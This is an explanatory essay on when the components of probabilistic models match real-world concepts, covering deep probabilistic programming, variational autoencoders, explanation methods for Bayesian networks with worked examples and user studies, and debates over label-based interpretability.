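# When the parts of a probabilistic model match real-world concepts, and why deep network parameters stay opaque

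## Latent variables, probabilistic programs and neural networks

A probabilistic model is a mathematical description of how data arise by chance. Some of its quantities are measured, such as a patient's temperature. Others are latent variables, which nobody observes and which must be inferred from the data, such as whether the patient has an infection. Scientists in many fields build such models, often choosing latent variables for which they already have a word. Dieng (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling*, even describes latent variables in general as carrying meaning, because they represent the hidden structure behind the data. A deep neural network, by contrast, turns an input into an output through several layers of arithmetic, and the numbers that govern the arithmetic come from an automatic training process, not from anyone's knowledge of the subject.

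Since about 2016, programmers have been able to combine neural networks and probabilistic models in the same program using deep probabilistic programming languages, some of which are libraries within an existing language. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel, 2018) examines how far two early examples, Edward and Pyro, keep the advantages of both approaches. One advantage it lists is explainability, the ability to give reasons for a prediction that a person can understand.

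### A coin and a digit classifier

The first program estimates the bias of a coin. The model has one latent variable, $\theta$, the probability that a toss comes up heads. The data are ten tosses, two of them heads.

Before looking at the tosses, the programmer has to state what values of $\theta$ are plausible. This is the prior, the probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the data come in. Baudart and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given $\theta$, the probability of this particular sequence of tosses is $\theta^2(1-\theta)^8$. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by that probability to give the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ once the data are in:

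$$p(\theta \mid \text{tosses}) \;\propto\; 1 \times \theta^{2}(1-\theta)^{8}.$$

A curve of the form $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, so the posterior is Beta(3, 9). Its mean is $3/12 = 0.25$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{27/1872}$, or about 0.12. The mean is a little above the observed frequency of 0.2 because a uniform prior has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail. About 97% of the posterior probability is on values of $\theta$ below one half, so the coin very probably favours tails, but after only ten tosses it is still quite uncertain how strongly.

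Each of those statements is directly about the coin, because the model defines $\theta$ as the chance of heads, which is what people mean by a coin's bias.

The other program reads handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. These feed a hidden layer of 1,024 units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the results, adds an offset and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. Ten output units then take weighted sums of the 1,024 results, and a function known as the softmax turns the ten sums into positive scores that add up to one. In symbols, with $x$ for the image and $h$ for the hidden layer,

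$$h = \max(0,\; xW^{h} + b^{h}), \qquad \pi = \mathrm{softmax}(hW^{y} + b^{y}).$$

The predicted digit is the one with the highest score in $\pi$. The first layer needs $784 \times 1{,}024 = 802{,}816$ weights and 1,024 offsets, and the second needs 10,240 weights and 10 offsets. Even this network, which is tiny by modern standards, has 814,090 parameters.

The programmer decided how many neurons there should be and how they connect. Nobody introduced any of the 814,090 numbers to represent a loop, a vertical stroke or any other feature of digits. Training starts with arbitrary values and gradually adjusts them all so that the predicted labels match the correct ones more closely. The hidden neurons come to respond to particular features as a by-product of this process. Baudart and colleagues consider this both the strength and the weakness of deep learning, because nobody has to design the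 features by hand, but explaining them in real-world terms afterwards takes "non-trivial reverse engineering".

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing parameters, activations and latent variables. A parameter is a number inside a network that is set during training and then stays the same for every input, such as the weight between the 400th pixel and the 17th hidden neuron. An activation is a neuron's value for a particular input, so the 17th neuron may have an activation of 0 for one image and 2.1 for the next. Once the image and the parameters are known, the activation can be calculated by arithmetic. A latent variable such as $\theta$ must be inferred, and it usually remains uncertain even after the data are observed.

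Researchers in the field use "latent variable" more loosely than this. Baudart and colleagues also apply the term to a network's weights, which is reasonable because nobody observes a weight and a Bayesian can put a prior on it like any other unknown. It is still safer to call a weight a parameter, even when it has a probability distribution, because calling it a latent variable hides a difference that matters for explanation. Someone put $\theta$ into the coin model to represent a property of the coin, whereas the weights are in the classifier because they are needed to compute its output.

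### Probabilistic programs

The coin model can be solved in one line of arithmetic, but most models have no such simple solution. Experts used to work out an inference method by hand for each new model. A probabilistic program removes most of that work. It is code that describes how random choices produce the data, and software uses this description to infer the latent variables.

For the coin, the program draws $\theta$ from the uniform distribution, then draws ten tosses that each come up heads with probability $\theta$. Running it forwards produces simulated tosses. To learn from real tosses, the programmer supplies the ten results and asks for the distribution of $\theta$ given those results. The Pyro version in the study does this by importance sampling, which for this model means trying 1,000 values of $\theta$ and weighting each by the probability that it would have produced the data.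 A value of 0.2 counts 4,096 times as much as a value of 0.8, because $(0.8/0.2)^6 = 4{,}096$. The weighted values approximate the Beta(3, 9) curve, and the programmer doesn't need to know its formula.

Sampling of this kind can be too slow for larger models. A common alternative is variational inference, in which the programmer picks a family of simple distributions and the software searches it for the member closest to the true posterior. In the coin example, Baudart and colleagues search among Beta distributions, a family that contains the exact answer, unlike the families available for complicated models.

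Edward and Pyro add neural networks to this scheme. Edward runs on TensorFlow and Pyro on PyTorch, two widely used deep learning frameworks. Neural networks can be added in two ways, which differ greatly in what a person can learn from inspecting the resulting model.

One way is to make the weights random, which turns the digit classifier into a Bayesian neural network. Its structure stays the same, but each of the 814,090 weights starts with a prior, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and inference replaces that prior with an approximate posterior. In the study's version, each weight's posterior is a separate normal distribution with a mean and a spread, so the software has to fit 1,628,180 numbers, twice as many as for the plain network. To classify an image, the program draws several complete sets of weights, runs the image through each resulting network and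 averages the scores. If the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain. This approach gives a better measure of confidence and reduces overfitting, the tendency to fit accidents of the training data. But the model's variables still represent only pixels, weights, hidden neurons and ten labels, and a distribution over any one weight is hard to interpret because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.

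The other way leaves the weights as plain numbers and uses the network as one link in a larger probabilistic model. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, explain this in terms of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a rule for how its distribution depends on its parents, the variables that point to it. Traditionally the rule was a lookup table or a linear formula. A neural network can replace it, taking the parents' values as input and producing the numbers that define the child's distribution. Suppose a model has a variable for a disease and an arrow from it to a chest X-ray. No one can write a table that gives the probability of every possible X-ray, but a network can learn the link. The model still has a disease variable that a person chose to include, and the opaque part is the network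 that connects it to the X-ray. This does not settle whether the variable keeps its meaning when the link is so flexible.

### The variational autoencoder

The latent variables have no such names in the standard example of the second approach, the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced this model, in which one network generates data from latent variables and another infers the latent variables from data. Baudart and colleagues build a VAE for images of handwritten digits, and it needs no labels. The model treats each 784-pixel image $x$ as generated from a short list of latent variables $z$, four in their illustration.

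The model generates an image in two steps. It first draws $z$ from the prior, a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. A network called the decoder then computes from $z$ the probability that each pixel is inked, and the model samples the pixels from these probabilities. Each image has its own value of $z$, whereas $\theta$ had one value for all ten tosses. Dieng calls variables like $\theta$ global and variables like $z$ local.

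Going from an image back to the $z$ behind it is hard because the exact posterior $p(z \mid x)$ requires the total probability of the image, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which sums over every possible $z$. With a neural network inside it, this integral has no formula, so a second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior. It takes an image and returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent variable, which together define a normal distribution $q(z \mid x)$. The same encoder is used for every image, so inferring $z$ for a new one takes a single pass through the network.

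Training has to fit both networks at once, and for this it needs a single quantity to maximise. One would like that quantity to be $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the real images, but the integral stands in the way. The solution is to split it. For any $z$, the rules of probability give $p(x) = p(x, z)/p(z \mid x)$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z \mid x)$, and averaging over values of $z$ from the encoder yields

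$$\log p(x) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The first term therefore can never exceed $\log p(x)$, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is an old term for $p(x)$). The gap between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$ is exactly the encoder's error, so improving the encoder shrinks it. Improving the decoder raises $\log p(x)$ itself.

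Since $p(x, z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$, the bound also has a form that is easier to read:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the image. The encoder turns the image into a distribution over $z$, the program draws a value from it, and the decoder uses that value to reconstruct the image. The term is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original pixels. For images with continuous pixel values and normally distributed noise of fixed variance, it reduces to the negative squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, plus a constant, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains.

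The second term is a charge for information. It compares the encoder's distribution for this one image with the prior, which is the same for all images. For a single latent variable the charge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^{2} + \sigma^{2} - 1 - \log \sigma^{2}\right).$$

If the encoder returns $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, its output matches the prior, so the variable carries no information about the image and the KL penalty is zero. If it returns $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it confines the variable to a narrow range away from the prior's centre, and the penalty is about 3.8. That precision is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 3.8. Without the penalty, according to *Mathematics of Data Science*, the encoder could shrink its distributions to single points, and the model would become an ordinary autoencoder, a network that only compresses and reconstructs data.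 The penalty also keeps the codes of the training images within the region that the prior covers, so a random draw from the prior is likely to decode into something that resembles a digit.

Training adjusts the networks by following gradients, but a random draw cannot be differentiated. Kingma and Welling solved this by writing the draw as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise from outside the network. Since $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are only added and multiplied, $z$ can be differentiated with respect to both. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough as long as each training step used a batch of about 100 images.

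The bound is higher when the latent variables help reconstruct the pixels with a small penalty, regardless of whether one of them tracks the slant of the digit, the thickness of the pen, or a mixture of both that has no name. The VAE thus has the same form as the coin model, with a prior, a posterior and a description of how the data were generated, but the programmer never decided what the latent variables would represent.

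### Three claims about explanation

In a short paragraph on explainability, Baudart and colleagues say that a prediction can come with an explanation in terms of domain concepts when the components of the probabilistic model correspond directly to those concepts. They consider this useful for high-stakes decisions and for openness about bias. Unfortunately, they say, putting a deep network into a probabilistic program does not make its parameters any less opaque, meaning that a person cannot tell from a parameter's value what it stands for or does. They see hope in disentangled representations, which are sets of latent variables that each capture one separate factor of variation in the data, and cite 2017 work by Siddharth and colleagues in support.

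The claims are about different objects. The first applies to the coin's $\theta$, and the second to the classifier's 814,090 weights, whether or not those weights have distributions. The third applies to quantities like the $z$ of a VAE, which are latent variables in form but have no meaning assigned in advance.

They concluded that it was still unclear how far deep probabilistic programming languages could make use of this advantage. The list of next steps at the end of the paper is more pessimistic and describes explainability as "inherently hard" in these languages. For several other shortcomings, such as repetitive code and leaky abstractions, the paper recommends improving the languages, but for explainability it recommends new work in machine learning. That seems right given the examples, since no change to Edward's syntax would have revealed what the 17th hidden neuron does.

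The evidence for this was thin, as the authors acknowledged. They studied a few short programs qualitatively and did not test whether the way a model was built helped anyone understand its predictions. The languages were also very new. Edward's author, posting on the project's forum as dustin (2018), confirmed in October of that year that maintenance had ended and pointed users to a successor, Edward2, which its developers describe on Google's *Edward2* page as a passion project they work on part-time. Pyro's latest version dates from June 2024, according to the release list on piwheels' *pyro-ppl* page. NumPyro, a related language that accepts much the same model code but runs on the JAX framework, is still under active development, according to PyPI's *NumPyro* page.

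## How a prediction is explained when each variable stands for a known thing

The coin model had one latent variable, but a model for medical diagnosis may have dozens of variables. An explanation of its predictions has to show how learning the value of one variable changes the probabilities of the others. Most research on such explanations concerns Bayesian networks, the diagrams of variables and arrows that Kingma and Welling used to show where a neural network can fit into a larger model.

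In 2002 Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, gave the usual definition. The arrows must never lead back to where they started, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that point to it. A variable without parents simply has a prior. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

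$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$ stands for the values of the parents of $x_i$. Missing arrows matter as much as the ones in the diagram, because leaving an arrow out amounts to assuming an independence. When a user learns the value of a variable, that value is a finding, and the findings together are the evidence. Software then uses Bayes's rule to calculate the posterior probabilities of everything else.

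### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

Suppose someone looks at a lawn in the morning and wants to know whether it rained overnight. The network has three variables: rain, the sprinkler and wet grass. Arrows run from rain and from the sprinkler to wet grass. No arrow connects rain and the sprinkler, so they are independent. The probability of rain is 0.2, and the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.3. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it rained and the sprinkler ran, 0.9 if it only rained, 0.8 if only the sprinkler ran, and 0.05 if neither happened.

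The calculation is easiest to follow as a count of 10,000 typical nights:

| Overnight | Nights | Wet mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 600 | 594 |
| Rain only | 1,400 | 1,260 |
| Sprinkler only | 2,400 | 1,920 |
| Neither | 5,600 | 280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,054 |

It rained before 1,854 of the 4,054 wet mornings, so seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.457. If the observer then learns that the sprinkler ran, only the first and third rows still apply. They contain 2,514 wet mornings, 594 of them after rain, so the probability of rain falls to 0.236.

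An explanation for a layperson could go as follows:

- It rains here on about one night in five.
- The grass is wet after 93% of rainy nights but only 27.5% of dry ones, so wet grass makes rain more likely, at about 46%.
- The sprinkler ran last night. It wets the grass four times out of five without any help, so the wet grass is now only a weak sign of rain, and the probability drops to about 24%.

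Anyone could check these statements against a few months of rain gauge readings, provided that the variable called "rain" really tracks rain. A neighbour who knows no probability theory could still object that the sprinkler has been broken since June.

The drop from 46% to 24% is an example of explaining away. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so learning only that the sprinkler ran doesn't change the probability of rain. Once we know the grass is wet, however, either could explain it, so evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. If we learn instead that the sprinkler stayed off, the probability of rain rises to 81.8%, because little else could have wet the grass.

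### Weight of evidence

The strength of a finding can be measured separately from the prior. Wet grass has a probability of 0.927 after rain and 0.275 without it, and dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 3.37. Bayes's rule then takes a simple form in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{rain}\mid\text{wet})}{P(\text{no rain}\mid\text{wet})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.927}{0.275} = 0.25 \times 3.37 = 0.843.$$

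The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds by likelihood ratios into addition, so a person can add up the findings for and against a hypothesis. With natural logarithms, the log odds of rain start at $-1.386$. Wet grass adds 1.215, which brings the odds to 0.843, or a probability of 0.457. The sprinkler then subtracts 1.002, leaving log odds of $-1.173$, or a probability of 0.236.

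The entries depend on the order in which the findings arrive. If the observer hears about the sprinkler first, that finding has a weight of zero, and the wet grass then adds only 0.213. The final balance is the same in either order, but one account has a large item for rain and a large item against it, while the other has a single small item. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, consider this one of the main difficulties for users of Bayesian networks. They measure each finding's contribution given everything else the user knows. In the lawn example, the wet grass then raises the probability of rain by 3.6 percentage points, from 20% to 23.6%, and the sprinkler lowers it by 22 points. This removes the dependence on order, but the contributions no longer add up to the total change.

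### What an explanation can be about

Lacave and Díez distinguished explanations of the evidence, of the model and of the reasoning. An explanation of the model shows what it contains, such as the arrows and tables for the lawn, to help experts build it or to teach newcomers about the subject. An explanation of the reasoning, such as the sentences about the lawn, shows how the findings led to a particular result, why they did not lead to a result the user expected, or what would have happened with different findings.

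Explaining the evidence means finding values of the unobserved variables that would account for it. A common choice is the most probable explanation, the single most likely combination of values. For wet grass, this is "sprinkler but no rain", with a probability of 47%. This answer is correct but easy to misread, because the total probability of rain is still 46%, including nights when the sprinkler was also on.

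In larger networks, the most probable explanation also includes values for variables that have little to do with the question. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) shows this on a small medical network called Asia. For a patient who is short of breath, the most probable explanation includes smoking and bronchitis, but it also gives values for a trip to Asia and an X-ray. An alternative is to find the combination of values for only some of the variables that best accounts for the finding. Each combination is scored by comparing how probable the finding is with and without that combination. Bronchitis alone scores 6.14, and the next best candidate scores 1.98.

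Derks and de Waal added the explanation of decisions, which shows a user whether the available information is enough to act on. Suppose a gardener will skip watering the pots if the probability of rain is at least 40%. Wet grass puts it at 46%, so the gardener would skip watering. But there is a 62% chance that the sprinkler ran, and if the gardener found that out, the probability of rain would fall to 24% and the decision would change. The probability that the decision would stay the same after checking the sprinkler, called the same-decision probability, is therefore only 38%, so it is worth checking first.

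Sensitivity analysis also helps explain a prediction, by showing how it changes when the numbers in the tables change. If the sprinkler runs on 10% of nights instead of 30%, the probability of rain given wet grass is 65% instead of 46%. Lowering the probability of wet grass after both rain and the sprinkler from 0.99 to 0.90 only moves the probability of rain from 46% to 45%. To improve this model, it is therefore more useful to check how often the sprinkler runs than to refine the second number.

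### From paths to sentences

A person can write the explanation by hand for a small network, such as one about a lawn. For larger networks, *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that selects the important chains of reasoning and turns them into text. The paper calls such a chain, or several chains that have to be explained together, a factor argument.

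The running example is the Asia network, which Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988 as a demonstration. It has eight yes-or-no variables. A trip abroad raises the risk of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the risks of lung cancer and bronchitis. The variable "tuberculosis or cancer" is true if the patient has either disease. It affects the X-ray result and, together with bronchitis, shortness of breath. The network's probability tables need 18 numbers, whereas listing the probability of every combination of the eight variables would take 255. In the example, the patient has an abnormal X-ray, a doctor has ruled out tuberculosis, and the question is whether the patient has lung cancer.

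The algorithm works in five steps.

1. It lists the paths from each finding to the variable in question, without passing through any variable twice.
2. It calculates the effect of each path, one table at a time. If $\phi$ is a table and the $\delta$'s are the changes in belief that have reached it so far, the change it passes on is
$$\frac{\sum \phi \prod \delta}{\sum \phi},$$
where both sums run over the incoming variables. The division removes whatever the table implied before any findings came in.
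3. It checks whether paths interact. If multiplying the separate effects of two paths gives roughly their joint effect, the text can present them separately. Otherwise it has to present them together.
4. It ranks the resulting arguments by strength, a logarithm of odds much like Good's weight of evidence, and keeps the strongest.
5. It fills in sentence templates. A change in the log-odds of more than 1 becomes "strongly", more than 0.5 "moderately" and more than 0.1 "weakly".

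In the example, an abnormal X-ray has a probability of 0.98 if the patient has tuberculosis or cancer and 0.05 otherwise, so it multiplies the odds of "tuberculosis or cancer" by almost 20. Because tuberculosis is absent, the whole increase goes to lung cancer. In the resulting text, the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, which in turn makes lung cancer much more likely because tuberculosis is absent.

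The interaction check is needed because evidence doesn't always combine by multiplication. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and a variable that is true only if both land heads. Its prior probability is 1/4, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that one coin landed heads multiplies the odds by 3. Treating two heads as separate arguments would multiply them by 9 and give a probability of 75% instead of the correct 100%. The same problem arises with the wet grass and the sprinkler, because learning about the sprinkler changes the probability of rain only once we know the grass is wet.

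The text can still mislead about the size of a probability. With the standard tables for the Asia network, the probability of lung cancer starts at 5.5%, and the two findings raise it to about 53%. "Strongly more likely" is a fair description of that change. However, the algorithm's short overview format includes only the inference that lung cancer is present, which is a poor summary of a probability near 50%.

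The sentences also describe only an approximation of the network's calculation. Sevilla and colleagues call their formula for the effect of a step purely heuristic. They compared its results with those of a standard inference method, using 200 random questions on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables. The probabilities differed by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, but their ranking was nearly the same, with correlations of 0.92 or more. The algorithm tended to overstate how strong the arguments were. It may be accurate enough for a user who wants to know which findings mattered most, but it is too coarse for anyone who needs to reproduce the network's probability.

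### A case from trauma medicine

The Asia network is a teaching example. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) uses a network for real emergency patients. This network predicts coagulopathy, a disorder in which blood fails to clot properly, from what doctors can observe in the first ten minutes of hospital care.

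The method judges how much each finding matters by removing the findings one at a time, recalculating the prediction and measuring how far the probabilities move. It lowers the threshold for importance until at least half of the findings pass, then checks whether each one pushed the prediction in the same direction as the evidence as a whole. In the lawn example with both findings known, the method would class the wet grass as supporting the slight rise in the probability of rain and the sprinkler as conflicting with it.

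For one patient, the network gave an 11% probability of coagulopathy, and the explanation had three levels. The first listed the findings that supported an increased risk, including fluids given before arrival, a low consciousness score and blood in the chest, followed by those that did not, such as normal lactate and no broken long bones. The second added two unobserved variables. The probability of a severe injury was 49%, more than three times that of an average trauma patient, but the probability that enough oxygen was reaching the tissues was 95%. The third listed how each finding affected those two variables.

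The middle level is probably the most useful part, because it turns a list of measurements into something a doctor might say: the patient is badly injured but has a good blood supply so far. It also depends most on what the variables mean, since nobody measured the two quantities it reports. The top level is worded less well, because the 14% increase in risk it describes is, in absolute terms, a rise from just under 10% to 11%.

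Kyrimi and colleagues tested the method with 16 clinicians on ten cases. Each clinician first assessed every case alone, then saw the network's prediction for all ten and the explanation for half of them. In 71% of the initial responses, the explanation included at least half of the evidence the clinician had named as important, although extra items did not lower the score. The explanation did not increase the clinicians' trust in the prediction or change their planned actions. For patients who did have coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation rated coagulopathy as more likely than those who saw only the prediction, but the result was borderline ($p = 0.048$) and one of several comparisons. The clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, and many found the last level too wordy.

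This was a small pilot study, and its design limits what it can show about understanding. The researchers used only cases that the network had classified correctly, so clinicians would have moved towards the right answer whether they understood the explanation or deferred to it.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Other studies relied even more on self-reports. Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 computer scientists and engineers from their professional network for an evaluation they describe as medical. They excluded four participants and compared factor arguments with Kyrimi's method and with a plain statement of how the probabilities had changed. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each explanation helped them understand. Factor arguments scored 4.1, Kyrimi's method 3.15 and the plain statement 3.24. Participants also chose factor arguments as the most helpful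 27 times out of 41. No question tested whether they had understood anything correctly.

*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) is an early report of a survey comparing four explanation methods. The full study is *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022). Participants played a detective investigating a stabbing and received notes on the case in the style of each method. They also received the network without any explanation, presented as if it were a fifth method. One method told alternative stories of the crime, one drew chains of argument, one was an earlier version of Kyrimi's method, and one explained the most probable combination of values in ordinary language.

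Butz's later thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024), states that the survey measured whether people said they understood, not whether they did. Nyberg and colleagues say the survey also measured comprehension, but Butz's description does not support that. Even before any answers arrived, some of the explanations needed explaining themselves, because readers had no way to know what Kyrimi's "levels" were or what it meant for an argument to have infinite strength.

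*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reports a study of 124 people, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks. They took a short course and a five-question quiz, then looked at a prediction about a car accident, first on its own and then with factor arguments. The researchers excluded people who rushed, gave worthless answers or scored below four on the quiz, which left 88. Most of those agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

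These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence, because there was no comparison group, everyone saw the explanation second, and the statements people rated before and after it were different. The quiz tested knowledge, but people took it before the explanation, so it cannot show what the explanation taught them. The written comments are more informative. Several people noticed that the text described a path as weakly raising the likelihood of severe damage, while the diagram showed a large increase, from 12.8% to 55.3% in one scenario. Nobody had told them that the text described the effect of a single path and the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence together.

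Nyberg and colleagues measured understanding in a separate study of 124 participants, whom they randomly assigned to see verbal explanations, visual ones, both or neither. Participants earned 25 pence for each correct answer. To keep common-sense guesses from distorting the results, the researchers made two versions of each test network, with different probability tables and different correct answers. One network concerned a fictitious skin condition that visiting a certain beach or using a brand of sunscreen might cause. According to one explanation, sunscreen use moderately raised the probability of the condition overall, even though the sunscreen itself slightly reduced it, because using sunscreen was a sign that the person had been to the beach, which greatly increased the probability.

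All three kinds of explanation improved people's answers to questions about the effect of a finding, the paths behind that effect, and the interaction between two causes of the same thing, which is where explaining away occurs. The gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks per one-mark question. Explanations made no detectable difference when people had to work out how an additional finding would change the result.

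The study gives good evidence that people can extract correct facts from these explanations, even about a pattern as awkward as explaining away. But the explanations often contained the answers to the questions on which people improved, and the group without explanations could not use the normal tools for entering findings or inspecting tables. There is no evidence from the study that people can reason with the network themselves after reading an explanation.

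### Large networks and wrong models

All of these studies used small networks or small parts of larger ones, and their methods scale poorly. The number of paths between two variables can grow factorially with the size of the network, and the number of combinations of paths grows exponentially with the number of paths. Sevilla and colleagues recommend factor arguments for networks of around 20 variables with few loops. Nyberg and colleagues say that their explanations, which describe every arrow on a path, suit only small networks. By comparison, Quick Medical Reference, a diagnostic system that Butz describes, covered more than 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms. A doctor would recognise the name of every one of those variables, but a complete account of how they interact would be too long to read.

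Leaving things out of an explanation can remove its main point. To save computation, Kyrimi's method removes only one finding at a time. Suppose a result requires two conditions, and the findings show that both are false. Removing either finding changes nothing, because the other still rules out the result, so the method gives both an importance of zero. Testing combinations of findings would solve the problem, but it would take too long for doctors in an emergency department. The method also looks for intermediate variables only in the target's immediate neighbourhood, so in a large network it can miss important steps further away.

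Another problem is that an explanation can accurately describe a network that is wrong. Suppose a sensor keeps the sprinkler off whenever it rains. The lawn network has no arrow between rain and the sprinkler, so its probability of rain given that the sprinkler ran is still 24%, when it should be zero. The sentences explaining this result would be as fluent as before and would still match the network's calculation.

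The direction of an arrow can mislead in the same way. Lacave and Díez point out that an arrow mathematically represents only a dependence between probabilities, and that it represents a cause only if the network's builder has grounds for reading it that way. The templates of Sevilla and colleagues nonetheless use the word "causes" whenever the reasoning follows an arrow's direction. That word may be unjustified if software learned the arrows from data.

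Explanations can help expose such mistakes, because a reader who knows the subject can object to a particular step. Lacave and Díez report that developers used explanation software to debug HEPAR-II, a medical network. They also note that a system can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, which a check of its accuracy alone would miss. This is an advantage of variables with known meanings, but it depends on the reader's knowledge. None of the user studies tested it by asking people to find the fault in a network.

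Clinicians have also asked how reliable a prediction is, which an explanation of the reasoning leaves out. ENDORISK is a network that estimates the risk that a patient's cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. It gives a probability for each patient but no indication of how reliable that probability is. Its intended users wanted that information, according to Bolt, Berghuis and colleagues.

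## What it takes for a variable to match a concept

The explanations of the wet lawn all relied on the variable called "rain" tracking rain, but nothing in the software guarantees that it does. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps two of the names, putting the sprinkler's numbers under "rain" and the rain's under "sprinkler". The network still predicts wet grass on 40.5% of mornings, so the mistake can't be detected from a record of wet and dry mornings. But on a wet morning, the network's probability of rain is now 62% instead of the correct 46%.

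A label is a piece of text attached to a component for people to read. A match is a relation between the component and the world. Let $C$ be the true state of a concept in some situation, such as whether it rained last night, and let $Z$ be the component's value. The component matches the concept over a range of situations if a simple translation $t$, the same for all of them, gives

$$t(Z) = C$$

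in every situation in the range, or in all but a small, stated share. In the correctly labelled lawn network, the translation is simply that "true" means it rained. In the mislabelled one, the variable called "sprinkler" still matches rain, and only people who trust the label go wrong.

After inference, a latent variable usually has a probability $q$ instead of a definite value, so a match requires two things. First, the probability must be calibrated, meaning that it rained on about a fraction $q$ of the nights when the network outputs $q$, or $P(C = 1 \mid q) = q$. Second, the probability must be higher, on average, on nights when it rained than on nights when it didn't. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because if it rains on 20% of nights, a program that outputs 20% every night is calibrated without tracking rain.

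A variable can match a concept under some conditions but not others. For example, a variable inferred from wet grass may track rain well in summer but badly in winter, when melting snow also wets the grass.

### The argument from random names

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, that people find causal networks easy to understand mainly because of their labels. The example is a larger relative of the lawn network. The season affects both rain and the sprinkler, either of them can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The argument has four steps:

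1. The calculations use only the arrows and the probability tables. The same code could model someone's sleep, with room temperature and exercise in place of rain and the sprinkler, and the next day's productivity in place of slipperiness.
2. Random strings could therefore replace all the labels without changing what the model does.
3. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Someone who finds a neuron that responds robustly and specifically to trees has interpreted that neuron.
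4. The equivalent task for a causal network is to remove the labels and work out what each node stands for. People are no better at checking that a node called "tree" represents trees than they are at checking a neuron.

Wentworth concludes that probabilistic models and deep networks pose the same problem. He even sees an advantage in deep learning, because people aren't tempted to think they know what an unnamed neuron means.

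This worry goes back to a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the paper criticises three mistakes common among AI researchers, including the use of "wishful mnemonics". In the main passage, quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott argues that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He advised naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

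McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. Programs of the time represented the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a HAPPINESS symbol to a STATE-OF-MIND symbol. Once STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the link looks much less impressive. In *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky replaces every name. A reader then can't tell whether the program is about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

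### What remains without the labels

Wentworth's first two steps are correct, as the swapped names on the lawn show. The other two are more doubtful.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepted the main point but considered the essay's title too strong, because the number of parts matters. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a deep network needs 5,000, he thought it reasonable to call the program more interpretable. But if the program had a trillion parameters and the network a quadrillion, people would understand neither. He would have preferred a title saying that systems based on logic and probability can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

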